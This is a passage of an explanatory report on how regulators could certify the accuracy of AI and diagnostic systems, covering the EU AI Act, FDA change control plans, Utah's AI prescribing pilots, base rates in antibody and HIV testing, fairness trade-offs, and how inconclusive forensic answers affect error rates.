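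Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, take the Act's reference to particular people literally. Two models that are each 90% accurate can disagree about as many as 20% of people if they make mistakes about different people. A job applicant among that 20% might lose an interview only because the developer happened to train one model rather than the other. Frohnapfel and colleagues want developers to retrain their models with small variations, record how often the versions disagree about each person, and share the results with users. The Act may only mean kinds of people, such as an age group, but the test is still useful because overall accuracy doesn't measure these disagreements, and it is fairly easy to run.

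Nobody has had to comply with Article 15 yet. The rules for sensitive uses will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for products from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July regulation that amended the Act, gives the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for changing the rules.

One of those standards is about accuracy. Following it will be voluntary, but once the EU has formally adopted it, authorities will presume that a developer who follows it complies with the Act. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues list the draft as prEN 18229-2, which covered both accuracy and robustness and was still being drafted in January 2026. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a web entry from StandICT.eu, lists a draft on accuracy alone as prEN 18229-4, so the drafters seem to have separated the two subjects.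 The entry describes requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector, so the standard is unlikely to set a minimum accuracy for particular uses such as exam marking or tumour detection.

### Four choices behind an "appropriate" level

Developers will therefore have to work out for themselves what "appropriate" means. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues divide this task into four choices, each of which can change whether a system looks good enough.

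The choice of metric determines which errors count. For the lesions in NHS England's white paper, DERM's maker could truthfully declare 82.1% accuracy, 92.9% sensitivity for melanoma or a 99.8% negative predictive value.

A developer who uses several metrics also has to balance them. A system that finds every melanoma and is right in half of its positive reports has an F1 score of 0.67, the same as a system whose sensitivity and positive predictive value are both two thirds. The F1 score does not show that the second system misses a third of melanomas. Reporting sensitivity and positive predictive value separately avoids this problem, but the developer then has to decide how high each must be.

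A system's measured accuracy depends on who is in the test. Suppose a test of 100 people includes 50 women and 20 people with dark skin, matching the population on both counts. If all 20 are men, the test does not measure how accurate the system is for women with dark skin. Developers can also get misleading results by putting photographs of the same patient in both the training data and the test data, because the system will later be used on patients who were not in the training data.

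The acceptance threshold, or pass mark, depends on what the system replaces. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that a system taking over dermatologists' regular check-ups should outperform dermatologists, while one that only assists family doctors could be less accurate. Even "as good as a doctor" is ambiguous, since it could mean an average doctor or the best one.

The paper concludes that uniform metrics and thresholds "cannot work" across so many uses, but it also opposes letting developers choose their own without oversight. It warns that compliance could become superficial and calls for regulators and auditors with enough expertise to challenge a developer's choices.

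### Planned changes and monitoring in the United States

The FDA authorises a medical device in the version its maker submits, and a significant change ordinarily requires a new application. That is awkward for software that developers keep retraining. In December 2022, Congress wrote an alternative into law, the predetermined change control plan. The maker's application describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them, and what risks they carry. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can release those changes without applying again.

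For example, the maker of a system for detecting retinopathy might plan to retrain it for a new camera. The maker could promise to test the retrained version on new patients and release it only if sensitivity is at least 85% and specificity at least 82.5%. A change control plan can therefore contain a pass mark. The maker proposes it for one device and one kind of change, and the FDA accepts it before anyone has seen the results. This also offers a way to check updates when software changes faster than anyone can run trials like MASAI.

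A plan covers changes to the software, but performance can also change when the patients or equipment change. In September 2025, the FDA (2025) asked the public how to measure AI devices' performance in real use and detect a decline. Newberger (2025), in *Request for Comments*, quotes the agency's explanation that static benchmarks and tests on past data "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments."

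The FDA's request for comments, which was open until 1 December 2025, created no new duties. Newberger, a lawyer who offers to help device makers with their comments, doubts that the FDA could impose monitoring on devices it has already authorised without a monitoring requirement. She argues that special requirements for AI devices would need a change in the law. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to approve devices on lighter evidence and monitor them afterwards, because the FDA may be unable to enforce the monitoring once it has approved a device.

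### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is trying this approach with AI systems that prescribe medicine. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can give companies temporary relief from state laws that impede a new product. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets Doctronic use AI for 12 months to renew prescriptions. The agreement states that it is not an endorsement or approval, although it has much the same effect for a patient who uses the service.

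A patient proves their identity and photographs the label of their medicine. The system checks a prescription database for anything more recent, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent tests. It either renews the prescription or passes the case to a doctor. The agreement lists 192 medicines, excludes controlled drugs, and forbids the system from starting a new treatment or changing an existing one. According to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, one medicine has since come off the list.

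Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that a second company, Nolla Health, received permission in October to go further. Its AI can write new prescriptions for acne, choosing from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Doctors' supervision becomes lighter in stages in both pilots:

| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Renewing existing prescriptions | Writing new acne prescriptions |
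| A doctor approves each prescription before issue | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| A doctor reviews prescriptions after issue | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| Doctors review a sample | 5–10% of renewals each month | Weekly |

Nolla's system makes a new treatment decision, yet doctors approve prescriptions for fewer of its first patients than of Doctronic's. That may be reasonable, since Doctronic's list includes blood thinners, which are much more dangerous than an acne cream.

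Moving from one stage to the next by counting patients is harder to justify. Doctronic's agreement requires the company to report several measures, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no figure for any of them. The state receives monthly reports and can end the agreement at any time for any reason, so it could act on a bad result. But nobody outside the office can know in advance what result would count as bad.

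The amount of supervision may also be less fixed than the agreement suggests. Under the agreement, doctors review every renewal for the 1,000 patients in the second stage, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases in that stage.

Small samples also often miss rare mistakes. Suppose Doctronic issued 10,000 renewals a month and ten of them were dangerous. Doctors who checked a random 5% would have about a 60% chance of missing all ten. They would probably find one within a few months, but by then dozens of patients could have received a dangerous prescription.

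### What agreement with physicians shows

When the pilot began, Deseret News (2026) reported Doctronic's statement that its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. The figure comes from a study that Doctronic's founders co-wrote, which covered 500 urgent-care telehealth appointments and no renewals. Treatment plans matched in 99.2% of those cases but the main diagnosis matched in only 81%, presumably because many minor illnesses call for similar treatment. The figure is weak evidence about whether a blood thinner is still safe for someone who has taken it for years.

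The results for actual renewals are lower. Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. The AI passed the other 28% of cases to a physician, who considered this appropriate 69% of the time and overcautious 31% of the time. For every 1,000 requests, those percentages work out roughly as follows:

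| | Physician would renew | Physician wants more information |
|---|---|---|
| **AI recommends renewal** | 655 | 65 |
| **AI passes the case to a physician** | 87 | 193 |

The AI and the first physician agreed in about 85% of cases. A system that renewed every request would have agreed with the physician in 74%. Of the 258 requests where the physician wanted more information, the AI recommended renewing 65, or about one in four.

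Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on an economics blog, calls the results "very reasonable" and reports a more flattering figure, that at least one of two physicians agreed with the AI's renewals in 97% of cases. If the second physician was right whenever they agreed with the AI, the AI wrongly renewed about 22 of every 1,000 requests instead of 65. But the second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the rate of agreement. A second physician would probably have questioned some of the other 655 renewals.

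The state's slides describe the system as generally overcautious, but that description depends on the same second opinion. The first physician judged the AI too cautious in 87 of every 1,000 cases and not cautious enough in 65, which is much closer to an even split.

These results still suggest that the AI does not renew prescriptions recklessly and can pick out many of the cases that need a doctor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months into the pilot, says that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Where its AI and physicians disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as "minor-to-moderate" at most.

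Agreement does not show that the renewals were safe, though. The reviewing physicians worked with Doctronic and based their judgements on the information its AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new medicine, the physician might also approve a dangerous combination, and the case would count as agreement. Physicians also make mistakes of their own. Doctronic says in its own proposal that they often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, so matching them may not be a high standard.

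Disagreement does not prove that the AI was wrong. Experts who reviewed the urgent-care cases with different diagnoses preferred the AI's performance in 36.1% of them. To find out who was right about renewals, the state would have to follow patients and record side effects, hospital visits and whether they kept taking their medicine. The status report schedules most measurements of benefit for later stages of the pilot.

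The rate of agreement could also change soon after the state measures it. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, now that physicians have found some of its referrals overcautious. That would in effect move the operating threshold, so fewer patients would wait for a doctor, but the AI would probably also renew more prescriptions that a doctor would have questioned. A change control plan like the FDA's would require the company to say beforehand how it would test such a change, and could limit the resulting increase in questionable renewals.

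### Objections to the pilots

In an April letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot and complained that it had learned of the pilot only after the agreement was in place. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) replied that the pilot was a controlled test in which a physician reviewed every renewal. That was a good answer for the first stage, but it won't apply once the AI sends prescriptions to pharmacies without prior approval.

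The American College of Physicians opposes that step until independent evidence shows that it is safe and effective. The state has started an independent evaluation, which could provide such evidence if it finishes before prior approval ends.

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports two further criticisms. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar who now sits on the state's advisory group, warns of "scope creep", in which a company substantially changes a product after its first approval and the changes do not get the same scrutiny. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that AI systems that act like clinicians need common standards of readiness, much as doctors need a licence. Without them, Utah could end up negotiating a separate safety standard for each of the roughly 40 further pilot proposals under consideration.

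### Whether varied uses rule out pass marks

Critics of this approach say that it certifies documents and lets developers choose their own standard. Levy and Perl make a version of this criticism when they object to laws that leave acceptable risk undefined. The criticism is only partly fair to Utah. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, outside experts review each proposal, and the company provides a demonstration version that state staff can try to break. The criticism applies more to the EU AI Act, because most developers of high-risk systems will assess themselves, and an authority might not read their reasoning until the system is on sale.

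Defenders of declared performance are right that no regulator could set one accuracy threshold for exam marking, policing and cancer detection. But regulators could set separate minimums for individual uses of AI, as the EU does for individual blood tests, starting with the most common and dangerous uses.

A better defence is that regulators have long experience with blood tests and very little with AI that renews prescriptions, so any pass mark Utah had chosen in January 2026 would have been a guess. But that is a reason to delay a pass mark until the pilot has produced some data. The state could then set one fairly easily. It could have two physicians judge the same requests independently, without seeing the AI's answer, and measure how often they agree. It could then require the AI to agree with physicians at least as often before it renews prescriptions without prior approval. In its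 slides, the state already claims that reviewers agree with the AI as often as with each other, so it evidently considers this comparison sensible.

Where no pass mark exists, regulators could at least stop developers from choosing the most flattering metric. They could require every developer of a yes-or-no system to publish how many true and false positives and negatives it produced at the threshold in use, along with a description of the people tested. Buyers could then calculate whichever measure they need, as they already can for DERM from NHS England's white paper.

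## Whether certification can ignore how common the condition is

Many regulators conclude that they should certify a system's sensitivity and specificity at a given operating threshold and leave the base rate to the user, because the base rate depends on the people the system examines. A manufacturer cannot control whether a clinic tests everybody or only people with symptoms, and base rates may differ greatly among the places that use the same product.

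The opposing view is that a certificate without a base rate misleads the people who rely on it. Someone with a positive result wants to know whether it is right, and may mistake a specificity of 95% for a 95% chance that it is. Manski (2020) argues in *Bounding the Predictive Values of COVID-19 Antibody Tests* that doctors need predictive values to assess risk and choose treatment, but that the medical literature regularly reports sensitivity and specificity instead.

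### Antibody tests in 2020

The United States tried the first approach early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Antibody tests look for signs of a past infection in the blood. On 16 March 2020, the FDA began to let companies sell them without waiting for a review, if they had validated the tests themselves and notified the agency. In *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests*, Shah and Shuren, then senior FDA officials, explain that the agency allowed this because the tests would help researchers estimate how many people had caught the virus and were not meant to diagnose current infections. According to *CDRH officials dissect early-pandemic test guidance missteps* (Oakes, 2021), 164 developers had tests on the market by the end of April.

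*Antibody (Serology) Tests for COVID-19* (West, Kobokovich and colleagues, 2021) describes a letter from 113 members of Congress who wanted to give citizens a simple way of "proving their immunity". Germany, Chile, Britain and the United States all considered certificates that would exempt people with antibodies from restrictions. Laredo, Texas, spent $500,000 on tests that it mistakenly believed would detect active infections. The manufacturer advertised a specificity of 97%, but the real figure was close to 20%.

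The FDA then introduced minimum accuracy thresholds. Taylor (2020) reports in *FDA creates umbrella emergency pathway for COVID-19 serology tests* that a test could qualify for a new authorisation by reaching 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity in a government laboratory. The laboratory would use at least 30 samples with antibodies and 80 without, which is too few to establish either figure firmly. On 4 May the agency extended the thresholds to all developers and gave commercial manufacturers ten business days to apply for authorisation and submit their data. It eventually barred 240 tests from distribution.

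The thresholds were a reasonable way to remove very bad tests, but they left open what a positive result from an acceptable test would mean. For 100,000 people and a test exactly at both thresholds, the results would be:

| Base rate | True positives | False positives | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 5% | 4,500 | 4,750 | 49% |
| 20% | 18,000 | 4,000 | 82% |
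| 50% | 45,000 | 2,500 | 95% |

In May 2020, the US public health agency CDC wrote that the share of people with antibodies was probably low in most populations (CDC, 2020). In a town where 1% of people had antibodies, 85% of immunity certificates based on this test would have gone to people without them.

Shah and Shuren acknowledged the problem on the day the FDA extended the thresholds to all developers. They wrote that even a high-performing test may give as many false results as true ones where few people have had the disease, and added: "This doesn't mean the test is bad". For the purpose the FDA originally had in mind, they were right. A survey does not need to know which positives are false, because it can correct the total:

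true share = (share testing positive − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate).

At a base rate of 5%, the test in the table would be positive for 9.25% of people. Subtracting 5 and dividing by 0.85 gives the correct base rate of 5%, even though about half of the positive results are wrong. The correction depends on knowing the error rates well. If the false positive rate were 3%, the same 9.25% would mean that 7.2% of people had antibodies.

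The best argument for leaving the base rate out of certification is that the same antibody test can be good for surveys and useless for immunity certificates, and a required minimum predictive value would have kept it from both uses. But this works only if users know their base rate and can calculate the predictive value from it. In spring 2020 nobody knew the base rate, and finding it out was one reason for buying the tests.

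The FDA eventually responded by publishing predictive values for each authorised test at a range of base rates. These values show large differences between tests that authorisation alone did not reveal. At a base rate of 5%, about half of the ADVAITE rapid test's positives are correct, compared with 93.4% for a laboratory test from Abbott. The published figures start at 5%, so a buyer in a town with a base rate of 1% would not learn from them that only about 16% of ADVAITE's positives there are correct.

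Base rates caused only some of the trouble in 2020. Laredo's tests would have been poor anywhere. Oakes reports that two FDA officials later wrote that they would not again let companies sell antibody tests without review, which is a lesson about checking manufacturers' claims. The base-rate problem remained after the FDA started checking them.

### WHO's rule for HIV

The same arithmetic applies to HIV programmes, where more is at stake because a false positive can put someone on lifelong treatment for an infection they do not have. The World Health Organization (WHO) requires each test to have a sensitivity of at least 99% and a specificity of at least 98%. It also requires the testing strategy, meaning the whole sequence of tests that leads to a diagnosis, to have a positive predictive value of at least 99%.

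A single test with the minimum sensitivity of 99% and specificity of 98% could rarely satisfy the second requirement, a positive predictive value of 99%. A positive result multiplies the odds that a person has HIV by the likelihood ratio, which is 0.99 / 0.02, or 49.5. A predictive value of 99% means odds of 99 to 1, so the odds before the test would have to be 2 to 1. Two thirds of the people tested would therefore need to have HIV.

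WHO's solution is to require several positive results in a row, each from a different product. If the products' errors are independent, every further positive multiplies the odds by 49.5 again. ASLM's *Evidence and rationale for using WHO HIV testing strategies and algorithm* (2023), a presentation from an African association for laboratory medicine, sets out this calculation, which gives the following predictive values:

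| Base rate | One positive | Two positives | Three positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 72% | 99.2% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 33% | 96.1% | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 71% | 99.2% |

Fonner, Sands and colleagues (2020) explain in *Country adherence to WHO recommendations to improve the quality of HIV diagnosis* that from 1997 WHO had one HIV testing strategy for places with a base rate of at least 5% and another for the rest. Under the version in force until 2019, a diagnosis required two positive test results where the base rate was at least 5% and three where it was lower.

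In 2019 WHO told every country to require three positive tests for an HIV diagnosis, because testing and treatment had succeeded. People who already know they have HIV have little reason to take a diagnostic test, so as programmes find more of them, the share of positives among those still being tested falls. WHO's *Preventing HIV misdiagnosis* (2023) reports that by 2023, 86% of people with HIV had a diagnosis and the share of positives in most testing services had dropped below 5%. A diagnosis based on two positive tests had therefore become less reliable, even though the tests themselves had not become worse.

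WHO's own model, which also allows for repeating tests that disagree, shows what the third test adds. These are its results for 100,000 people at a base rate of 1%:

| | Two positives required | Three positives required |
|---|---|---|
| False diagnoses of HIV | 47 | 1 |
| Missed infections | 10 | 12 |
| Inconclusive results | 41 | 87 |
| Positive predictive value | 95.4% | 99.9% |
| Cost | $365,198 | $366,830 |

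The third test costs little because only people with two positive results take it. It costs about $35 for each false diagnosis avoided, far less than a lifetime of unnecessary treatment would.

The older rule had also proved hard to apply. Fonner and colleagues reviewed 91 national policies and found that only 24 followed WHO's advice. Of the 79 countries with a low base rate, at least 35 still diagnosed HIV after two positive tests. Cost and supply may explain some of this, but the health ministries were working from published guidance on a single disease. A hospital or police force that buys an AI system is unlikely to do better if the regulator leaves it to account for the base rate alone.

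In a sense, the 2019 rule also ignores the base rate, since it is the same for every country. This works because the predictive value of three independent positives stays above 99% even when only one person in a thousand has HIV. A certificate can safely omit the base rate if the system performs well enough at the lowest base rate its users are likely to encounter.

### When tests make the same mistakes

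That margin depends on the tests failing independently. Suppose the second test wrongly flags 20% of the people whom the first test wrongly flagged, instead of 2%, and the third test wrongly flags 20% of those whom both earlier tests wrongly flagged. At a base rate of 1%, two positives would then have a predictive value of 71% instead of 96%, and three would reach only 92%. Each test would still meet WHO's minimums when evaluated alone.

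Kosack, Shanks and colleagues (2017), in *Designing HIV Testing Algorithms Based on 2015 WHO Guidelines*, point out that WHO developed its strategies using theoretical tests with no shared errors. The researchers tested eight real products on samples from six African testing sites. Among 1,474 samples without HIV, Determine gave false positives for 124 and Vikia for 61. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong on about five of the same samples, but both were wrong on 46. The collection contained unusually many samples that had been hard to classify, which made false positives more common than in routine testing, but this alone is unlikely to explain so large an overlap.

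At Kitgum in Uganda, simulated diagnoses that used Determine followed by the SD Bioline test had a predictive value of only 92.7%, although SD Bioline's specificity there was 98.6%. Kosack and colleagues could not tell whether this was a local pattern or chance. In a study of household survey data in Nigeria, which WHO cites, two positives also had a lower predictive value than independent tests at WHO's minimums would reach (94% rather than 97%, at a base rate of 1.4%).

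Some manufacturers use the same viral proteins in their tests, or sell another company's test under a new name. *Quality HIV Testing* (Msimanga, 2023) therefore advises countries not to combine products from one manufacturer. WHO also recommends that each country try its candidate products on local HIV-negative samples before choosing a combination. *Heterogeneity of false reactivity profiles of HIV assays* (Accrombessi, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) collected the results from 14 countries. Nine found at least one pair of products that gave a wrong result on the same sample. Three pairs that shared errors in Mali did not share any in Zambia, so one country's results don't reliably predict another's.

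The same caution applies to using one AI system to confirm another's positives. Two systems trained on similar images may well fail on the same patients, and certifying each one separately would not reveal this, so somebody has to test them together. In HIV testing, a national programme has that job, but if a regulator certifies AI products one at a time, the job may not be assigned to anyone.

### Groups with different base rates

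Base rates can also differ between groups of people who use the same system, and this creates a conflict that no amount of testing can remove. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives it from an identity. In a group with base rate p, true positives make up p × sensitivity of all cases, and false positives make up (1 − p) × false positive rate. The ratio of false to true positives is also (1 − PPV) / PPV, where PPV is the positive predictive value. Setting the two expressions for this ratio equal gives

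false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity.

If two groups have different base rates but the same predictive value and sensitivity, their false positive rates must differ unless the system produces no false positives.

Take two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 50% and 20%. The regulator can require the system to have the same error rates in both groups, or the same predictive value:

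| | Group A | Group B, same error rates as A | Group B, same predictive value as A |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| True positives | 400 | 160 | 160 |
| False positives | 100 | 160 | 40 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 50% | 80% |

If the two groups have equal error rates, a positive result is right 80% of the time in Group A but only 50% of the time in Group B. If they have equal predictive values instead, a healthy person in Group A is four times as likely to get a false positive as one in Group B. The regulator could equalize both the false positive rate (at 5%) and the predictive value (at 80%) by letting sensitivity in Group A fall to 20%, but the system would then miss 400 of that group's 500 cases.

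Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk score. The company behind COMPAS replied that high-risk scores were about equally reliable for both groups. Both statements were correct. In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. If the score had equal predictive values and equal sensitivity for both groups, those base rates alone would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. COMPAS also had a higher sensitivity for Black defendants, which widened the gap.

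Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for systems that report probabilities. They consider three conditions:

- the probabilities are well calibrated in each group
- people with the condition get the same average score in both groups
- people without the condition get the same average score in both groups

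A short calculation shows why these conditions conflict. Let y be the average score for people with the condition and x the average for people without it. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate, p, so p = p × y + (1 − p) × x. Rearranging gives p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y). If x and y are the same in both groups, the base rates must be the same too, unless the system is perfect, with x = 0 and y = 1. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a system can come close to meeting all three conditions only if it is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The result also applies to human judges and doctors.

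Base rates can change because people may behave differently if a system is likely to catch them. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that a regulator could then, in theory, equalise the groups' base rates and satisfy both requirements. But if obeying the rules is generally harder for one group, the regulator would have to attach different consequences to the result for each group, which many people would consider unfair in itself.

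The result rules out having both error rates and predictive values equal across the groups, but a certification standard can still set minimum standards for both. Suppose the system in the example had 80% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate in both groups. Its predictive value would be 94% in Group A and 80% in Group B, so it would still meet a minimum predictive value of 80% in each group. A regulator has to choose between the measures only if it wants both to be equal or if no available system can meet the minimums.

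When certification requires a choice between equal error rates and calibration, how the system is used matters more than the mathematics. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, and equal false positive rates for detention decisions, where a false positive means locking up someone who would not have offended. It recommends calibration for a score that a doctor interprets using one threshold for all patients, because the same score should mean the same risk for every patient.

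### Stating a minimum base rate

A certificate could include the base rate without fixing it in advance. Bayes' rule gives the lowest base rate at which a positive result is reliable enough for a particular use:

minimum odds before the test = required odds after a positive / likelihood ratio.

For a test exactly at the FDA's thresholds, the likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.05, or 18. For the Abbott test, the FDA's published counts give a ratio of about 268. The minimum base rates are very different:

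| Required predictive value | Test at the FDA's thresholds | Abbott test |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.3% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 33% | 3.3% |
| 99% | 85% | 27% |

A regulator deciding whether a certificate can omit the base rate would need to know the lowest base rate at which people will use the system and how reliable a single positive result must be before they act on it. If the lowest base rate is comfortably above the minimum needed for that reliability, sensitivity and specificity are enough. If it is below the minimum, the regulator could restrict the system to people at higher risk or require a second, different test before anyone acts.

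Certification has to consider the intended use, as DERM, the skin cancer system, shows. Among patients referred to hospital, where one lesion in 40 was a melanoma, about one in nine of DERM's melanoma reports was correct. If the public used the same software on their phones and one lesion in a thousand was a melanoma, only about one in 200 of those reports would be correct, even if sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. Evidence that justifies using DERM in hospitals is therefore little help in deciding whether to allow it on phones.

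Sometimes nobody can estimate the base rate, as with Covid-19 antibodies in early 2020. A regulator could then approve a test for surveys first, and allow people to rely on individual results once the surveys have shown how common antibodies are.

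## How to count cases where no answer is given

Sensitivity, specificity and predictive values are defined for systems that answer yes or no every time, but many systems can also decline to answer. A fingerprint examiner may call a smudged print inconclusive, and a chatbot may reply that it does not know. A regulator that limits errors has to decide whether to count these responses as right, wrong or neither, and the choice can change an error rate from under 1% to over 60%.

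### The FBI–Ames firearms study

Firearms examiners compare microscopic marks on a bullet from a crime scene with marks on bullets fired from a suspect's gun. In 2016, PCAST found only one well-designed study of how often examiners are wrong. The FBI and Ames Laboratory, a US government research laboratory, have since completed a larger one. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022) reports its results for 173 examiners from 41 states, who made 8,640 comparisons, half of them between bullets and half between cartridge cases.

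For each comparison, an examiner received one questioned item and two known items from a single gun. The questioned item might not match, so examiners could not just pick the closest candidate. About a third of the pairs were true matches. The researchers deliberately made the test hard by using steel-jacketed bullets, which pick up marks poorly, and many guns with consecutively made barrels, which tend to leave similar marks.

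Examiners could report an identification (same gun), an elimination (different guns) or one of three grades of inconclusive. These are the results for bullets, with the three grades combined:

| | Identification | Inconclusive | Elimination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Same gun** | 1,076 | 288 | 41 | 1,405 |
| **Different guns** | 20 | 1,861 | 961 | 2,842 |

The error rates depend on what one does with the middle column:

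| Inconclusives count as | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20 / 2,842 = 0.70% | 41 / 1,405 = 2.9% |
| Neither (left out) | 20 / 981 = 2.04% | 41 / 1,117 = 3.7% |
| Errors | 1,881 / 2,842 = 66.2% | 329 / 1,405 = 23.4% |

Firearms examination would meet PCAST's 5% limit on false positives under either of the first two methods but fail it badly under the third. Swofford, Lund and colleagues at the US standards agency NIST point out in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* (2024) that PCAST preferred to leave inconclusives out.

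When examiners can give a third answer, such as "inconclusive," a low false positive rate no longer guarantees high specificity. The false positive rate here is 0.70%, but examiners correctly eliminated only 33.8% of the bullets from different guns.

### How caution lowers an error rate

*How to make better forensic decisions* explains that an examiner who can answer "inconclusive" has two cut-offs instead of one, and gives no answer for anything between them. Suppose again that scores average 70 for pairs from the same source and 50 for pairs from different sources, with a standard deviation of 10. For different-source pairs, three choices of cut-off give these results:

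| Cut-offs | False identifications | Inconclusive | Correct eliminations | False positive rate without inconclusives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 only | 15.9% | 0% | 84.1% | 15.9% |
| 50 and 70 | 2.3% | 47.7% | 50.0% | 4.4% |
| 40 and 80 | 0.1% | 84.0% | 15.9% | 0.8% |

The scores separate the two groups equally well in every row, but moving the cut-offs apart lowers the false positive rate to 0.1% if inconclusives count as correct and to 0.8% if the tester leaves them out. Leaving them out is only a partial remedy because the examiner still chooses which cases to answer. Swofford and colleagues imagine a method that calls every comparison inconclusive. It has no false positives or false negatives, but it is as useless as the medical system that always answers "no".

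Examiners do need the option to answer "inconclusive", though. Monson and colleagues list many reasons a bullet may carry too little information, including corrosion, dirt and damage on impact. They argue that an examiner who is unsure should say so instead of guessing, and that this protects suspects from false identifications. But in *Planning, design and logistics of a decision analysis study* (2022), Monson, Smith and Bajic acknowledge that three grades of inconclusive may tempt examiners to avoid committing themselves.

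### Whether an inconclusive can be an error

Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich argued in 2020 that some "inconclusive" answers are mistakes. An examiner makes a mistake by calling a pair of bullets inconclusive when the marks are clear, or by giving any other answer when the marks are too poor to support one, even if that answer happens to be true. They proposed that a panel of experts, or the majority of examiners in the study, should decide which pairs have marks clear enough to support a conclusion.

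There is some evidence that firearms examiners often answer "inconclusive" on pairs that contain enough information to decide. *Inconclusives, errors, and error rates in forensic firearms analysis* (Dorfman and Valliant, 2022) describes a study in which an algorithm compared one type of mark from one model of gun. The algorithm never needed to answer "inconclusive" and was wrong 1.25% of the time, while examiners called 28.2% of a sample of the same comparisons inconclusive. Dorfman and Valliant hesitate to generalise from such a narrow test.

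Majority opinion is a poor guide to these mistakes. Monson and colleagues cite a palm-print study with 45 cases in which one examiner declared an identification and the consensus was that the prints came from different people. The consensus was wrong in 36 of them. A likelihood ratio would be a better guide where one is available. Dorfman and Valliant suggest that "inconclusive" might be the right answer only when the ratio is between 1/8 and 8. In the example with two cut-offs, that range corresponds to scores of about 50 to 70, so an examiner who used cut-offs of 40 and 80 would be too cautious.

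Hal Arkes and Jonathan Koehler would score a firearms examiner's "inconclusive" as neither correct nor incorrect. They argue that the examiner has said only that the evidence is insufficient, and has made no claim about the gun that could be true or false.

This matters more when there are more inconclusives. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, made a similar objection to a handwriting study, where leaving out inconclusives raised the false positive rate only from 3.1% to 3.6%. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Kukucka*, answered that they had not treated inconclusives as correct, since these did not count towards the true positive or true negative rates either. Their reply is fair if readers see all four rates, but courts often hear only one of them.

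Heike Hofmann, Alicia Carriquiry and Susan Vanderplas calculate separate error rates for the examiner and the process. An examiner who reports "inconclusive" because a gun marks bullets poorly has done nothing wrong, but the process has still failed to establish where the bullet came from. For bullets from different guns, the examiner's error rate is 0.70% and the process's is 66.2%. In advice for courts on the website of CSAFE, a US research centre for forensic statistics, they warn that the usual method gives misleadingly low rates because it includes inconclusives in the total but never counts them as errors.

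Dorfman and Valliant conclude that the study shows only that the false positive rate is between 0.70% and 66.2%. Their main reason is that the examiners knew they were taking a test that could affect their profession's reputation, which gave them a motive to answer "inconclusive" about pairs they would have called identifications in a real case. Also, when examiners re-examined bullets from different guns, they repeated their first answer only 64.7% of the time.

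However, the upper bound is far too high as an estimate of false accusations. To reach it, examiners in real cases would have to declare a match for every inconclusive pair, including 745 pairs that they thought leaned towards different guns. If they declared a match only for the 268 pairs that leaned towards the same gun, the false positive rate would be 10.1%, still fourteen times the published figure. A rate that high is possible. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* describes a 2023 proficiency test in which, excluding an easy comparison, 19.2% of answers about bullets from different guns were false identifications, even though examiners called about half the comparisons inconclusive.

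### Splitting inconclusives between examiners and items

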